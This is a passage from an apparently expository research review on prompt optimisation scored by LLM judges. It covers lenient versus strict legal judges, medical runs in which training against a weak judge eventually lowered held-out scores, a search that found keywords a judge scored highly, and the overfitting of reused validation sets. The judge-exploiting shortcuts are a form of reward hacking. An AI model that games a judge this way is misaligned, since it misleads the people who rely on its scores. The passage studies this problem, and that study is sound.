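| gpt-oss-20b | 7.17 | 3.40 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.50 | 2.79 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.92 | 4.72 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.06 | 5.97 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

For all four models, prompts tuned on the lenient judge gained more with the strict judge than prompts tuned on the strict judge gained with the lenient one. The transfer ratio was not higher in that direction for every model. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.60 from lenient to strict and 0.68 from strict to lenient. For three of the four models, tuning on the lenient judge produced the better prompt even by the strict judge's scores. Tuning on the lenient judge may therefore have produced better prompts in general, not just prompts that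 transferred better.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback was mostly about content that an answer should have left out, so the optimiser produced narrow prohibitions and rules for particular cases, such as how to treat a general partnership for tax. The lenient judge's feedback was mostly about omissions, which led to general advice on how to structure a legal analysis. The tuned prompts support this account, but the search ran only once for each combination of model and judge, so chance differences between searches could explain part of the pattern.

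The two judges may also share a bias. The researchers read the answers to ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were longer than the originals. No panel of lawyers graded the test answers.

Elganayni and colleagues also had the optimiser use the lowest score from three judges, with only one answering model, but this did not help. The resulting prompt gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one. Taking the lowest score had prevented over-optimisation in some of the reward model experiments, but they suspect that here the judges' conflicting feedback held back the search.

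These results seem to conflict with the medical runs, in which training against a weak judge eventually lowered the held-out score. One hypothesis is that the legal search optimised less strongly. It changed only the prompt, kept one version per round, and needed instructions that worked across 60 courses, whereas the medical training changed the model's parameters over hundreds of steps. The held-out score in the medical runs also rose at first, so the legal search may have stopped while both scores were still rising.

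Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and Wahi's experience is some evidence against it. Those searches typically ran for about five iterations, yet one of them found the keywords that the judge scored highly. A short search may be enough when a single instruction can produce the shortcut.

A judge can also be lenient without being inaccurate. Qwen3-32B scored the original answers only 1.3 to 6.4 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 did, and leniency is harmless if it is uniform. The weak medical judge, however, favoured answers that half met its criteria. Running the legal search for many more rounds, with both judges scoring every version, would show whether the strict judge's score eventually falls.

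### How a validation set wears out

An optimiser can overfit a validation set without copying its items into a prompt. Each decision to keep or reject a prompt depends on those items, so the prompt that is kept increasingly reflects their peculiarities. In Hu and Tang's main study, the proxy gap with 16 items had grown by an average of 7.6 points in generations 1 to 3, 11.8 in generations 4 to 10, and 13.6 in generations 11 to 20. With 256 items, it had grown by 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7 points.

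The problem is worse over a whole run than in a single decision. A run with four new prompts in each of 20 generations tests 80 prompts on the same items, and the keep-if-better rule ends with the highest scorer. If all 80 were independent and had a true accuracy of 50%, the winner's score on 16 items would be about 30 points too high, compared with about 13 points for the best of a single generation.

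Drawing a new selection set for each generation prevents this accumulation but may not produce a better prompt. Hu and Tang tried it on TREC with 64 items, in an exploratory comparison with three runs of each type. The held-out gain was 14.4 points with new sets and 21.3 with a reused one. The runs with new sets accepted twice as many changes, and a larger share of them were harmful. A reused set may have protected the current prompt because its lucky score was hard to beat. The runs with new sets also had fewer valid candidates, which could explain some of the difference.

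Hu and Tang recommend measuring the gain on items not used in the search. Scoring the original prompt and the current one on 64 such items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search budget when the selection set had 16 items. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

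Those 64 items remain held out only if nobody uses the result to choose a prompt. If a team scored ten prompts on them, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and released the winner, the winning score would overstate that prompt's accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. Giummarra and colleagues point to the reusable holdout, a statistical method for keeping a test set valid through repeated queries, but neither they nor Hu and Tang tested it.
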